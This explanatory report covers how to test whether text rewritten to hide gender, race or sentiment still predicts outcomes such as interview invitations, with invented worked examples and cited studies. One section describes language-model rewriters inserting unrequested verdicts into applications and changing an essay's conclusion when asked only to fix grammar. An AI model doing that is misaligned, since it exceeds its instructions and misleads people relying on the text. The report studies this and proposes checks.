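# Testing whether text rewritten to hide a sensitive attribute still predicts the outcome

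## What the test asks

Employers, hospitals and police forces hold large amounts of free text about people, and much of it reveals a person's gender, race or age. One remedy is for software or an editor to remove, replace or rephrase words so that neither a reader nor a computer model can identify the characteristic being hidden, called the *sensitive attribute*. The result is the *rewritten text*. People still need to use it, perhaps to decide whom to interview or to reach a diagnosis, and the *outcome label* is the answer it should help them predict. Evaluators therefore predict the outcome label once from the original documents and once from the rewritten ones, and compare the scores.

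### A job application and its cues

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) built pairs of job applications that differ in names, pronouns and other words that signal gender. In one pair, the same HR administrator appears as Mrs. Emily Walker, with the pronouns she/her, and as Mr. Ryan Allen, with he/him. Mrs. Walker is "understanding" and a "people manager", while Mr. Allen is "technical" and a "technical lead". Their jobs, schooling and skills are worded identically. The researchers made such versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five language models to estimate a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by roughly 1% to 3%.

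Deleting the name, the "Mrs." and the pronouns would still leave "people manager" in the text. A phrase like this is a *proxy*, something in the text that is not the sensitive attribute but helps to predict it. Keita and colleagues varied descriptive words separately from the name, honorific and pronouns on 300 résumés. Wherever the name, honorific and pronouns had a statistically detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. The researchers added those words themselves, following stereotypes, so the split may not hold for real résumés, but it shows why rewriting has to change more than names, honorifics and pronouns.

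Rewriting proxies can also change information a recruiter might care about. In *Detect and Perturb*, He, Majumder and McAuley (2021) rewrote real reference letters for applicants to a graduate programme. In one sentence, a student's course had made "this lovely girl really popular" in the classroom; after rewriting, it had made "this young student really shine". The rewrite removed the student's gender, but it also replaced her popularity with something that sounds more like praise for ability. It is hard to judge from one sentence whether that matters to an admissions committee, so evaluators measure the effect over thousands.

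### Why hiding the attribute is not enough

In defining the task, *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2024) points out that an empty text hides gender perfectly. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting*, got empty text in practice when they trained a system to hide a US politician's party in comments on that politician's Facebook posts. At its strongest setting, the system produced an empty sentence for every comment in the test set. A program guessing the party was then right exactly 50% of the time, the best possible result on that measure.

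Milder versions of the same trade-off are more common. Xu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who mentions 18 years of working experience and is therefore probably over 40. Writing "more than 10 years" obscures the engineer's age a little, and cutting the phrase obscures it more. If the job requires fifteen years' experience, either edit removes information the recruiter needs.

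A good rewriting d(W) of the original text W has to hide the sensitive attribute Z and still predict the outcome label Y.

- **Independence:** d(W) ⊥ Z, meaning that the rewritten text and the attribute are statistically independent. Someone who reads the rewritten text is no better placed to guess Z than someone who knows only how common each value of Z is.
- **Predictability:** other variables, Y among them, stay about as predictable from d(W) as they were from W.

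Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues call the second property minimal intrusiveness. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) combine both properties in one optimisation problem, written in this report's notation as: minimise I(d(W); Z) subject to I(d(W); Y) ≥ α. Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. The user sets α as the least information about the outcome they will accept. An empty text makes both quantities zero, so it fails for any α above zero. The two requirements can also conflict, because a text that is independent of gender cannot perfectly predict an outcome that differs between men and women.

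*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that the editor leave alone words that describe people who need no protection. Predicting the outcome label reveals unnecessary edits to those words only if the edits make the prediction worse.

### From lists of numbers to readable text

The requirement to hide a sensitive attribute while still predicting the outcome is older than text rewriting. Cerrato and colleagues trace it to Richard Zemel and co-authors, who about a decade earlier began to turn records about people into lists of numbers, called representations, with the sensitive attribute removed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied this idea to tweets. They trained a network to predict sentiment while a second network, the adversary, tried to recover the author's race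 from the first network's internal numbers. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0% on balanced data, no better than chance. A new network of the same design, trained afterwards on the same numbers, reached 56.0%. Even when such methods work, they produce lists of numbers that a recruiter cannot read.

Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, swapped words one at a time for words more typical of a chosen gender, and checked only informally whether the meaning survived. In 2019, Xu and colleagues rewrote whole sentences by translating them from English into French and back, using a system trained with a penalty for output that revealed the attribute. They aimed to protect job and loan applicants. DEPEN, a system by He and colleagues, masks the words that most reveal the attribute and generates replacements, steering them until a gender predictor is evenly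 split between genders. In 2024, Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues had GPT-4 do the rewriting, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Newer systems still use the double check. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) pairs a sentiment prediction with a prediction of the writer's gender or identity, and *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) reports that its method lowered scores by at most 1.8 points on tasks that teachers and course platforms might run.

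### Turning the requirements into scores

Nobody can compute the mutual information between a pile of job applications and gender directly. Evaluators train a *classifier* instead, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a text to a category, and see how well it does. They score it on *held-out data*, documents that played no part in its training, because a classifier can memorise the documents it learned from. One classifier predicts the outcome label. Another predicts the sensitive attribute, and its success on rewritten text is the *attribute leakage*. (Whether to train afresh on the rewritten text is a separate choice.)

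*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct. It is hard to interpret without the *chance level*, the score of a predictor that ignores the text. For accuracy, this is usually the share of the most common class. The Python library scikit-learn includes such a predictor, *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*. If three of four cases are positive, it predicts "positive" every time and scores 75%. A classifier also assigns a probability to each prediction, called its *confidence*, which can fall even when the prediction stays correct.

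A third measure, *AUC*, avoids the problem of common and rare classes. *Classification*, a page of Google's machine-learning course, defines it as the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, however rare the positives are.

A sensitive attribute is hidden when a model's guesses about it score close to chance. A score far below chance means the text still reveals the attribute, because reversing the guesses gives a score far above chance. Duong and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping every sex cue they could find in a set of medical case descriptions, such as "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". A language model guessing the patient's sex from the swapped text scored an AUC of 0.18. Reversing its guesses gives 0.82, which is a clearer separation than the 0.74 it scored when the same words were blacked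 out. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77.

### An invented example, and how much signal survives

Suppose an employer has 2,000 held-out applications, 1,000 from men and 1,000 from women, and the outcome label records whether each applicant was invited to interview. The employer invited 60% of the men and 30% of the women, for a total of 900 invitations and 1,100 rejections. A predictor that always predicts "rejected" is therefore right 55% of the time. Later sections reuse these made-up figures.

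A classifier reading the original applications reaches 92% accuracy. Light rewriting brings it to 90%, heavy rewriting to 82%. The useful quantity is how much of the margin over chance is left, the *retained outcome signal*:

retained outcome signal = (accuracy after − chance level) / (accuracy before − chance level)

| Applications | Correct out of 2,000 | Accuracy | Points above chance | Retained outcome signal |
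|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,840 | 92% | 37 | 100% |
| Light rewriting | 1,800 | 90% | 35 | 35/37, about 95% |
| Heavy rewriting | 1,640 | 82% | 27 | 27/37, about 73% |

Dividing 82 by 92 would have overstated the result for the heavy rewriting, at 89%, because guessing that every applicant fails would already score 55. *DP-MLM* (2024), which describes a word-by-word rewriting method, uses the plain ratio, though it also reports points above always guessing the most common class. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) subtracts the guessing score first, as here, and its figures show how much difference this makes. One task was to predict whether reviews on the site Trustpilot were positive, scored with F1, a measure that combines two kinds of error. One rewriting lowered the score from 99.57 to 98.73. Nearly all the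 reviews were positive, so guessing "positive" every time would have scored 96.68. The margin over guessing fell from 2.89 points to 2.05, so about 71% of it survived, whereas the plain ratio would give 99%.

The formula gives a meaningless result when the original classifier has learned nothing. On Yelp reviews, Meisenbacher and colleagues got a score of 95.03 from the original text, 1.32 points below constant guessing, and 94.32 from one rewritten version, 2.03 points below. The formula would suggest that the rewritten text retained 154% of the signal, even though the classifier had found none in the original. An evaluator should check that the original score clearly beats constant guessing before computing any ratio.

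Meisenbacher and colleagues also compute the same ratio for the sensitive attribute and subtract it from the outcome ratio to get a single number, called relative gain. An untouched text scores 1 − 1 = 0 and an empty text scores 0 − 0 = 0, so relative gain can't be used to tell these very different results apart.

### Four possible results

Keeping the two scores apart gives four cases.

| | Outcome kept | Outcome lost |
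|---|---|---|
| **Attribute hidden** | The result the rewriting aims for, if stronger classifiers also fail to find the attribute | The rewriting cut too much, or the outcome classifier had been leaning on the attribute and its proxies |
| **Attribute not hidden** | The rewriting did too little; the high outcome score earns it no credit | The rewriting damaged the text and protected nobody |

Published results fall into all four cases. The rewritten reference letters in He and colleagues' paper seem to hide the attribute and keep the outcome. Accuracy on gender fell from 92.5% to 51.6%, while accuracy on the admission decision barely moved, from 63.2% to 63.0%. But the paper reports no chance level for admissions. If the most common decision covered 55% of the test cases, the rewritten letters kept about 97% of the outcome signal. If it covered 63%, the classifier had learned almost nothing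 from the original letters, so the rewriting had almost no outcome signal to remove.

One of the rival systems in the same experiment did badly at both hiding gender and preserving the information that predicts admission. Gender could still be predicted from its rewrites with 92.0% accuracy, but accuracy for admission dropped to 58.2%. In the sentence about the lovely girl, the system changed "lovely" to "excited" but kept "girl".

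GPT-4 removed too little when Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues had it strip the sentiment from 2,000 Amazon reviews while keeping everything else. Sentiment is hardly a personal characteristic, but here it serves as the attribute to hide, with the product category as the outcome. Classifier accuracy on the category was almost unchanged, going from 94.6% to 94.5%. Accuracy on sentiment fell only from 88.5% to 75.7%. Since about half the reviews were positive, chance is about 50%, so roughly two thirds of the sentiment signal remained.

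The empty sentences that Xu and colleagues obtained are the extreme case, in which hiding the attribute removes everything else too. The loss was less drastic in their experiment on tweets. As they strengthened one method, accuracy in predicting the author's race fell from 86.3% to 65.8%, and accuracy in predicting the tweet's sentiment fell from 74.1% to 65.7%. Neither "hidden" nor "lost" quite fits those numbers. The boundaries in the table are a matter of degree, and where to draw them depends on what the text is for. Retaining 73% of the signal might be enough for sorting applications into rough piles but far too little for rejecting anyone.

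## Choosing the outcome label and the documents

A hospital that hides patients' sex in its notes could test the rewritten notes by using them to predict kidney failure, heart disease or pregnancy. Even flawless rewriting would affect accuracy differently for each, because knowing a patient's sex barely helps to predict kidney failure, helps somewhat with heart disease, and rules out pregnancy for about half the patients. Evaluators therefore need to know how the outcome label relates to the hidden attribute before they interpret a change in accuracy.

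### How the label relates to the attribute

Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, removed gendered words from notes in MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. Women made up 44% of its patients and 43% of its cases of acute kidney failure. The *base-rate gap*, the difference between two groups in how often the outcome is positive, is therefore close to zero for this diagnosis. A rewriter could in principle hide sex completely without making kidney failure harder to predict. If accuracy falls, the rewriter has damaged information that it didn't need to change to hide sex.

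Women were only 35% of the cases of coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, so a classifier can use "he" in the original notes as a weak clue to the diagnosis. Hiding the patient's sex removes that clue, so accuracy may fall even if the rewritten note keeps every symptom and test result.

In the previous section's invented example, the employer invited 60% of the men and 30% of the women, a base-rate gap of 30 points. Someone who knew only each applicant's gender could predict "invited" for every man and "rejected" for every woman, and would be right about 600 men and 700 women, or 65% of the time. That is 10 points above chance, while the classifier that reads the whole application is 37 points above chance. So if accuracy falls by a few points after rewriting, the evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the rewriting removed qualifications or only gender.

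Pregnancy is worse, because being female is part of what the label means. Suppose a hospital has notes on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 200 of the women are pregnant. Always predicting "not pregnant" is right 90% of the time. Now suppose the rewritten notes hide sex perfectly. Whatever a note contains, the patient is then as likely to be a man as a woman, so the chance of pregnancy can't exceed one half:

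P(pregnant | d(W)) ≤ P(woman | d(W)) = P(woman) = 0.5

When the rewriting hides sex, the text never makes pregnancy more likely than not, so a classifier's accuracy can't rise above 90%. The retained outcome signal is then zero, and any rewriting that scores above zero has revealed something about sex. An evaluator should leave such labels out of the main score and list them separately, as information the hospital loses by hiding sex.

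Many diagnoses are more closely tied to sex than heart disease but less so than pregnancy. Minot and colleagues deleted words from patients' notes, starting with those whose use differed most between men's and women's notes. They scored their classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Deleting the 268 most gendered words cut the score for predicting sex from above 0.9 to about 0.2. At the highest level of deletion they compared, most of the ten most common diagnoses lost between 5% and 40% of their score, but urinary tract infection lost all of it. Women were 61% of those cases, and the researchers suggest that anatomy may explain the loss. The highly gendered words also included medical terms such as "hysterectomy". But the infection classifier scored only 0.23 before any deletion, so even a small absolute drop was a large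 share of its score. When the researchers repeated the test with a simpler classifier on 123 diagnoses, they found little relation between the share of women among the patients and the loss in score.

### Labels that survive almost any rewriting

Even a label unrelated to the attribute can make a poor test if a classifier can predict it from a few words. In the Amazon reviews, product category is such a label. A camera review will usually contain the word "camera", and a rewriter hiding the reviewer's opinion has no reason to delete it. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues tested six model-written versions of the reviews, including two paraphrases that weren't meant to hide anything. Accuracy on the category was between 94.5% and 95.5% for all six, compared with 94.6% for the originals, so this label doesn't help in choosing between the versions.

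They chose to hide sentiment because it tends to run through a whole review instead of sitting in one sentence. An outcome label is likewise a more demanding test when the evidence for it is spread through the document. If the evidence that predicts an interview lies in dates, duties, achievements and the way they fit together, a careless rewriter has many chances to damage it. The evidence for a job category is much harder to damage. One résumé that Keita and colleagues used, from the category "sales", is headed "Senior Sales Assistant/ Sales Support" and lists "sales" among its skills. A classifier would still get its category right if a rewriter garbled every date.

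Rewriting can also remove much of a document's content without making coarse outcomes much harder to predict. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small language models rephrase hospital notes, without trying to hide any attribute. Classifiers trained and tested on the rephrased notes predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and the patient's payment category about as well as classifiers using the originals. But when the researchers broke a sample of notes into single factual claims, they found that one model, Llama-3.1, had kept only 59% of the original claims, and only 31% in notes longer than 2,000 words. The loss became visible when the task was to assign diagnosis codes from a list of about 8,000, where the F1 score dropped by 4% to 10%.

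A quick way to check whether a label is too easy to predict is to train a second classifier on the original documents using only, say, the twenty most informative words. If it does nearly as well as the full classifier, a high score after rewriting mostly means that the rewriting kept those twenty words.

Some documents state the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes legal datasets for predicting the relevant statutes from the facts of a case, where some case descriptions cite those statutes by number. The researchers masked every number in the text. Similarly, if a job application is stamped "invited 12 March", the stamp needs to be masked in both the original and the rewritten version.

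### Balanced and unbalanced tweets

Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 how much the make-up of the data can change a result. They had wanted to study credit, insurance or hiring decisions, but knew of no suitable public data, so they used tweets. The outcome labels were sentiment, which they took from emojis in the tweet, and whether the tweet mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions so that a classifier had to work from the remaining words. The sensitive attributes were the author's gender, age and race. An earlier project had estimated race from the author's location and language.

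In the balanced version of the data, each outcome was equally common in both groups. In the unbalanced version, one group supplied 80% of the positive cases and 20% of the negative ones. Leakage below again means how accurately a second classifier recovered the attribute from the outcome classifier's internal numbers, not from rewritten text. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Outcome | Attribute | Outcome accuracy, balanced | Outcome accuracy, unbalanced | Leakage, balanced | Leakage, unbalanced |
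|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4% | 79.5% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Mention | Race | 81.2% | 86.0% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5% | 76.8% | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mention | Age | 74.7% | 77.5% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

Imbalance raised leakage in all four rows, though barely for age, and raised outcome accuracy in three. The link between race and sentiment in the unbalanced data can explain the 12-point jump for sentiment. A classifier trained directly on race identified it correctly in 83.9% of tweets. In the unbalanced data, someone could ignore sentiment, guess the author's race from the text, and then guess the sentiment that is more common for that race. If the errors are independent, this works 0.839 × 0.8 + 0.161 × 0.2 ≈ 70% of the time, more than the 67.4% that the classifier got from reading sentiment in the balanced data. Gender was harder to identify, at 67.7%, so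 the same method works only about 61% of the time. That is well below the 77.5% available from the words themselves, which may be why imbalance did not raise outcome accuracy in that row.

Imbalance can also make a method for hiding the attribute look better than it is. When Elazar and Goldberg added the adversary described earlier, sentiment accuracy dropped by 2.7 points in both versions, to 64.7% in the balanced data and 76.8% in the unbalanced data. The retained outcome signal was 84% in the balanced data and 91% in the unbalanced data. The method therefore seems to preserve more in the unbalanced data, where it also hid race less well (leakage was 60.6%, compared with 56.0% in the balanced data).

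They trained and tested the attribute classifier on balanced data in every case, because otherwise it could have scored well on gender just by detecting the outcome. The invented applications have this problem too. Guessing "man" for everyone invited and "woman" for everyone rejected is right 65% of the time, so a rewritten text that preserved the decision perfectly would seem to reveal gender even if it contained no other trace of it.

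To balance those 2,000 applications, an evaluator would draw equal numbers from each combination of gender and decision. The smallest combination is the 300 invited women, so the balanced set has 1,200 applications and a chance level of 50%. Gender doesn't predict the decision in this set, so results on it show whether the rewriting damaged other evidence. Results on the full set show what the employer would experience with its real mix of applicants. Both are worth reporting if the balanced set is large enough to detect the change of interest.

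### Preparing the documents

The evaluator should record the rate of positive outcomes within each group, as well as how the positive cases divide between groups. Nine of the ten diagnoses in Minot and colleagues' study had more male than female cases, but for several this was mainly because the database held more men. Without the total for each group, a reader can't tell whether the groups have different base rates or the sample just contains more people from one group.

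All documents about one person, including every rewritten version, belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined 30 anonymous job profiles with 40 names, had each language model write the resulting 1,200 résumés, and tested whether classifiers could recover the gender of the name after anonymisation. With a random split, résumés built from the same profile would have landed on both sides, and a classifier might have learned the quirks of the 30 profiles. The researchers therefore kept all résumés from a profile on one side, and repeated the split 30 times because there were so few profiles. The danger is greater when the label is an outcome. If an applicant was rejected twice, and one application is in the training data and the other in the test data, a classifier can recognise the applicant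 and predict the second rejection without having learned anything about qualifications.

The rewriter must not see the outcome label. Some methods supply it on purpose. *RAZOR* (2024) describes a system for removing misleading shortcuts from training data, in which a language model receives each text with its label and rewrites the text to fit that label. A second model checks that the new version fits. This is suitable for preparing training data, but it would be circular as a test of what survives rewriting. Labels can also reach the rewriter indirectly, through a folder called "rejected", a recruiter's comment at the foot of a form, or prompt examples that all come from successful candidates.

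### When the rewriter adds the verdict

A language model can include its own guess at the outcome in the rewritten text, even if it never sees the label. For example, when asked to remove gender from a job application, it may summarise two pages of experience as "a strong candidate for this role". If these assessments agree with the employer's decisions more often than chance, the outcome classifier can base its predictions on them alone.

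Suppose the heavy rewriting of the invented applications removed enough evidence to lower accuracy to 82%, but the model also added a verdict to each one that matched the employer's decision 90% of the time. A classifier relying on the verdict alone would be 90% accurate. The retained outcome signal would then be about 95% instead of 73%, and heavy rewriting would look as harmless as light rewriting.

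Rewriting can make an outcome easier to predict, even though a rewriter that sees only the original text can't add information about the decision. In the notation of the previous section, I(d(W); Y) ≤ I(W; Y). But mutual information counts everything an ideal reader could extract, and real classifiers extract less. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that counts only the information a given class of models can use. A rewriter can raise that amount by doing the classifier's reasoning for it. In the paper's study of written explanations for answers to true-or-false questions, adding one sentence such as "The answer is True" to a good explanation raised a simple usefulness score from 0.121 to 0.673, though the explanation was no better.

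It is unclear how often models add verdicts when rewriting job applications, but they do change conclusions in other texts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One essay concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. A model asked only to correct the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages". Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives. When asked for general revisions, they used more positive words and more negative ones.

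Rewriting does not always flatter the applicant. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) measured the tone of arguments that a Llama model had improved, including versions of the same student essays, and found that about 46% became clearly more negative and 27% clearly more positive. Even when a rewriter adds praise, outcome accuracy rises little unless the praise goes mainly to applicants whom the employer invited.

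The usual measures of text quality may not catch an added judgement. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had one model rephrase a passage in a patient's record and then add a possible diagnosis that the record did not contain. A second model summarised the record with and without the addition. When the added diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, the addition caused it to appear in about 25% of summaries, almost always as a possibility, and the standard quality scores barely changed. The comparison is sound because both records contained the same rephrased passage and differed only in the added diagnosis. However, the researchers planted these diagnoses, so the experiment does not measure how often a model adds one spontaneously.

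Several checks can find verdicts in rewritten applications:

- **Look for unsupported phrases.** A separate model, which also must not see the label, compares each rewritten text with its original and lists whatever the original does not support. *AgenticSum* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of check on medical summaries, which forbids the model to accept a statement merely because it is plausible. That matters here, since "a strong candidate" is often a plausible reading of a good résumé.
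- **Find the words that give the answer away.** Jiang and colleagues trained a small, simple model on the explanations alone and calculated which words drove its predictions. An evaluator can do this for original and rewritten applications and compare the lists. If "impressive" or "limited" becomes a strong predictor only after rewriting, the rewriter has probably been grading.
- **Remove the judgements and score again.** If accuracy drops from 90% to 82% once the added verdicts are gone, 82% is the better estimate of what survived.
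- **Compare with a paraphrase control**, a version that the same model rephrased without any instruction to hide the attribute. When Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues did this with GPT-4, accuracy on sentiment rose from 88.5% to 89.9%. They suggest that models may amplify signals when they paraphrase, though a rise that small is within their margin of error.

Telling the rewriter not to evaluate the applicant also helps, but the checks are still needed, given what happened to the essays under "grammar only".

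### A choice among three labels

Suppose the invented employer has three candidate labels for its 2,000 applications: whether the person applied for a sales job, whether the employer invited them to interview, and whether they have at least five years' relevant experience. Two assessors determined the experience label by reading the original applications. The evaluator trains the full classifier and the twenty-word classifier on other applications and gets these made-up results.

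| | Sales job | Interview | Five years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive among men | 55% | 60% | 52% |
| Positive among women | 45% | 30% | 48% |
| Chance level | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Accuracy from gender alone | 55% | 65% | 52% |
| Accuracy from twenty words | 96% | 68% | 61% |
| Accuracy from the full text | 97% | 92% | 85% |

The sales label is the least useful for this test, even though it is predicted most accurately. Twenty words account for 46 of the 47 points of accuracy above chance, so almost any rewriting would pass.

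The interview label is closest to what the employer needs to know, and twenty words account for only 13 of its 37 points. Its weaknesses are that gender alone accounts for 10 points, because of the base-rate gap, and that the interview decisions may have been unfair. The experience label has almost no base-rate gap. If its accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, losing gender could hardly explain the drop, and the evaluator would know that the rewriting had damaged dates or duties.

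The two labels work better together, with interview as the main label, scored on all 2,000 applications and on the balanced 1,200, and experience as the second. A report with only one number would use the interview label. The experience label needs an extra precaution because a rewriter can add up the dates in a career history and write "over five years' experience" at the top, which is true and looks harmless but gives the classifier the label.

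## Training outcome classifiers on the original and the rewritten text

A classifier's outcome score on rewritten text depends on which texts it was trained on. Suppose a classifier trained on original job applications has learned that "MSc" goes with an invitation to interview, and the rewriter always spells it out as "master's degree". The classifier may do worse on the rewritten applications, although they contain the same information. A classifier trained on rewritten applications could learn from "master's degree" instead.

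The evaluator trains a *fixed classifier* on original texts and applies it unchanged to rewritten ones. The evaluator trains a *retrained classifier* from scratch on rewritten texts and tests it on other rewritten texts.

### Four pairings of training and test text

With two versions of every document, an evaluator can pair training and test text in four ways. The accuracies below are made up. They describe the light rewriting from the first section, where a retrained classifier produced the 90% figure.

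| Training text | Test text | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | How well do the applications predict the decision before any rewriting? | 92% |
| Original | Rewritten | What happens if the employer feeds rewritten applications to the classifier it already has? | 84% |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | How well can a classifier do on rewritten applications once it has learned their wording? | 90% |
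| Rewritten | Original | Can rewritten applications train a classifier that will then process ordinary ones? | 88% |

The fixed classifier does eight points worse on rewritten applications than on originals. Retraining recovers six of those points, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar wording. The retained outcome signal is 29/37, or about 78%, for the fixed classifier and about 95% for the retrained one. The 78% figure is relevant to an employer that can't change its classifier, while the 95% figure is the better measure of what the rewriting removed.

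The 95% is still only an estimate. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026), a paper on measuring the effects of wording, uses a general rule that also applies here, that any trained classifier's error rate is an upper bound on the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. The retrained classifier is wrong 10% of the time, so the best possible classifier for rewritten applications is wrong at most about 10% of the time. The fixed classifier's 16% error doesn't show that information is missing, because the retrained classifier does better on the same texts. But the 8% error on the originals is also an upper bound. If a stronger classifier could get that down to 4% and no classifier could beat 10% on the rewritten applications, the rewriting would have raised the lowest possible error rate by six points instead of two.

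Retraining can also recover accuracy for a bad reason, if the classifier learns to use verdicts that the rewriter added. Testing the retrained classifier on the original applications helps to expose this, because they don't contain those verdicts and a classifier that depended on them would do badly. In the example, the classifier scores 88% on original applications, so added verdicts are unlikely to explain much of its 90% on rewritten ones.

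To make the four scores comparable, the evaluator should use the same training applicants and the same test applicants each time, and change only the version of their applications. The evaluator should also tune each classifier the same amount. Otherwise a retrained classifier might score higher only because it was tuned more.

### When nobody can retrain the classifier

In *Tau-Eval*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2025) built software for testing anonymised text. Its standard test uses a fixed classifier because people often have to send anonymised text to a model they cannot retrain or modify. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of eight datasets, then used several programs to replace personal details in the test texts.

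When the language model Gemini Flash 1.5 replaced the personal details, accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell only slightly, from 95.2% to 94.8%. Accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 98.5% to 77.1%. For hate speech, F1 fell from 83.0 to 41.6, below the 50.0 expected from random guessing. Presidio, a program that finds and replaces names and similar details without rephrasing the rest, lowered these last two scores much less, to 97.9% accuracy for fake news and an F1 of 80.0 for hate speech. But it caught only 66.4% of the personal details, compared with Gemini's 98.4%.

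The two large drops may have different causes. Loiseau and colleagues suspect that language models tone down hateful text because their developers trained them not to reproduce it. If so, the evidence is gone and retraining the classifier would recover little. For fake news, the fixed classifier may have failed because the model's prose was smoother. A smaller Gemini model, asked to disguise each author's style, brought fake-news accuracy down to 47.9%, slightly below random guessing at 50.4%. This doesn't establish that the evidence is gone, because the classifier would score about the same if it put nearly every rewritten article in one class. Training on rewritten articles, which the software has a setting for, would help show whether the rewriting removed the evidence or only changed the style.

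Retraining a classifier on the rewritten text doesn't always restore its score. In *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025), researchers had scientific ideas paraphrased repeatedly and trained classifiers to tell human ideas from ideas written by language models, using many combinations of paraphrasing stages for training and testing. Scores fell as the paraphrasing went on, even when the training and test texts came from the same stage, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the drop.

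### Hiding the sentiment of 2,000 reviews

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues used retrained classifiers throughout their 2024 experiment on hiding the sentiment of Amazon reviews while keeping the product category, or topic. GPT-4 and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, rewrote all 2,000 reviews under three kinds of instruction:

- **Paraphrase:** rephrase the review without changing its meaning.
- **Few-shot:** make the sentiment neutral and keep all other information, following three worked examples.
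- **Chained prompts:** first list the parts of the review that seem to express sentiment, then rewrite it without them.

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues scored each version of the reviews by first turning every review into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. They averaged the numbers that DistilBERT, a small language model, produces for each piece of the review. For each version, they then trained separate sentiment and topic classifiers on 80% of the reviews and tested them on the other 20%. Both classifiers used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. The margins below are 95% intervals.

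| Version | Sentiment accuracy | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% ± 3.5 | 94.6% ± 2.6 |
| Mistral 7B, paraphrase | 89.1% ± 3.7 | 95.1% ± 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 87.7% ± 2.3 | 95.1% ± 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B, chained prompts | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 95.3% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-4, paraphrase | 89.9% ± 3.4 | 95.1% ± 2.4 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 82.4% ± 4.5 | 95.5% ± 2.4 |
| GPT-4, chained prompts | 75.7% ± 4.4 | 94.5% ± 2.3 |
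| Human editors (152 reviews) | 80.0% ± 14.5 | 84.2% ± 16.5 |
| Edited embeddings | 52.4% ± 5.4 | 94.6% ± 2.6 |

Chained prompts worked better than worked examples alone for both models, but a classifier could still predict sentiment from GPT-4's best version far more accurately than chance. Chance for topic is 17.8%, the share of the most common category. Topic accuracy was 76.7 points above chance on the best GPT-4 version, compared with 76.8 on the original text.

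The edited embeddings come from a method called mean projection, which finds the direction that separates the average positive review from the average negative one and removes it from every embedding. This hid sentiment almost completely from logistic regression without making the topic harder to predict. But logistic regression uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, and a classifier that combines them in more complicated ways might still recover the sentiment. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) presents a newer method meant to remove the traces such a classifier could use, but like mean projection, it doesn't produce a readable review.

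The human result is much weaker evidence than the rest. Three people followed the same two steps as the chained prompts, but they edited only 152 reviews. If the researchers also split these 80/20, the test set had about 30 reviews, and each one changed accuracy by more than three points. The interval for sentiment runs from 65.5% to 94.5%, which includes both the score for the original reviews and GPT-4's best result. A classifier trained on about 120 reviews will usually do worse than one trained on 1,600, so the low topic score doesn't show that people damaged the text more than GPT-4 did. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the originals of the same 152 reviews.

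Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues conclude that people as well as models may find it hard to separate sentiment from the rest of a review. The human figures are consistent with this but are only weak evidence for it. The experiment used a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer models, so the 75.7% figure doesn't show what current models can do.

### Controls that separate the causes of a loss

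When a language model hides gender in an application, it also changes sentence structure, vocabulary and length. The paraphrase control, which only rephrases the text, measures the effect of those other changes. In the Amazon experiment, GPT-4's paraphrases scored about the same as the originals on both labels. Rephrasing alone therefore didn't make sentiment harder to detect, so the drop to 75.7% must have come from the attempt to hide sentiment.

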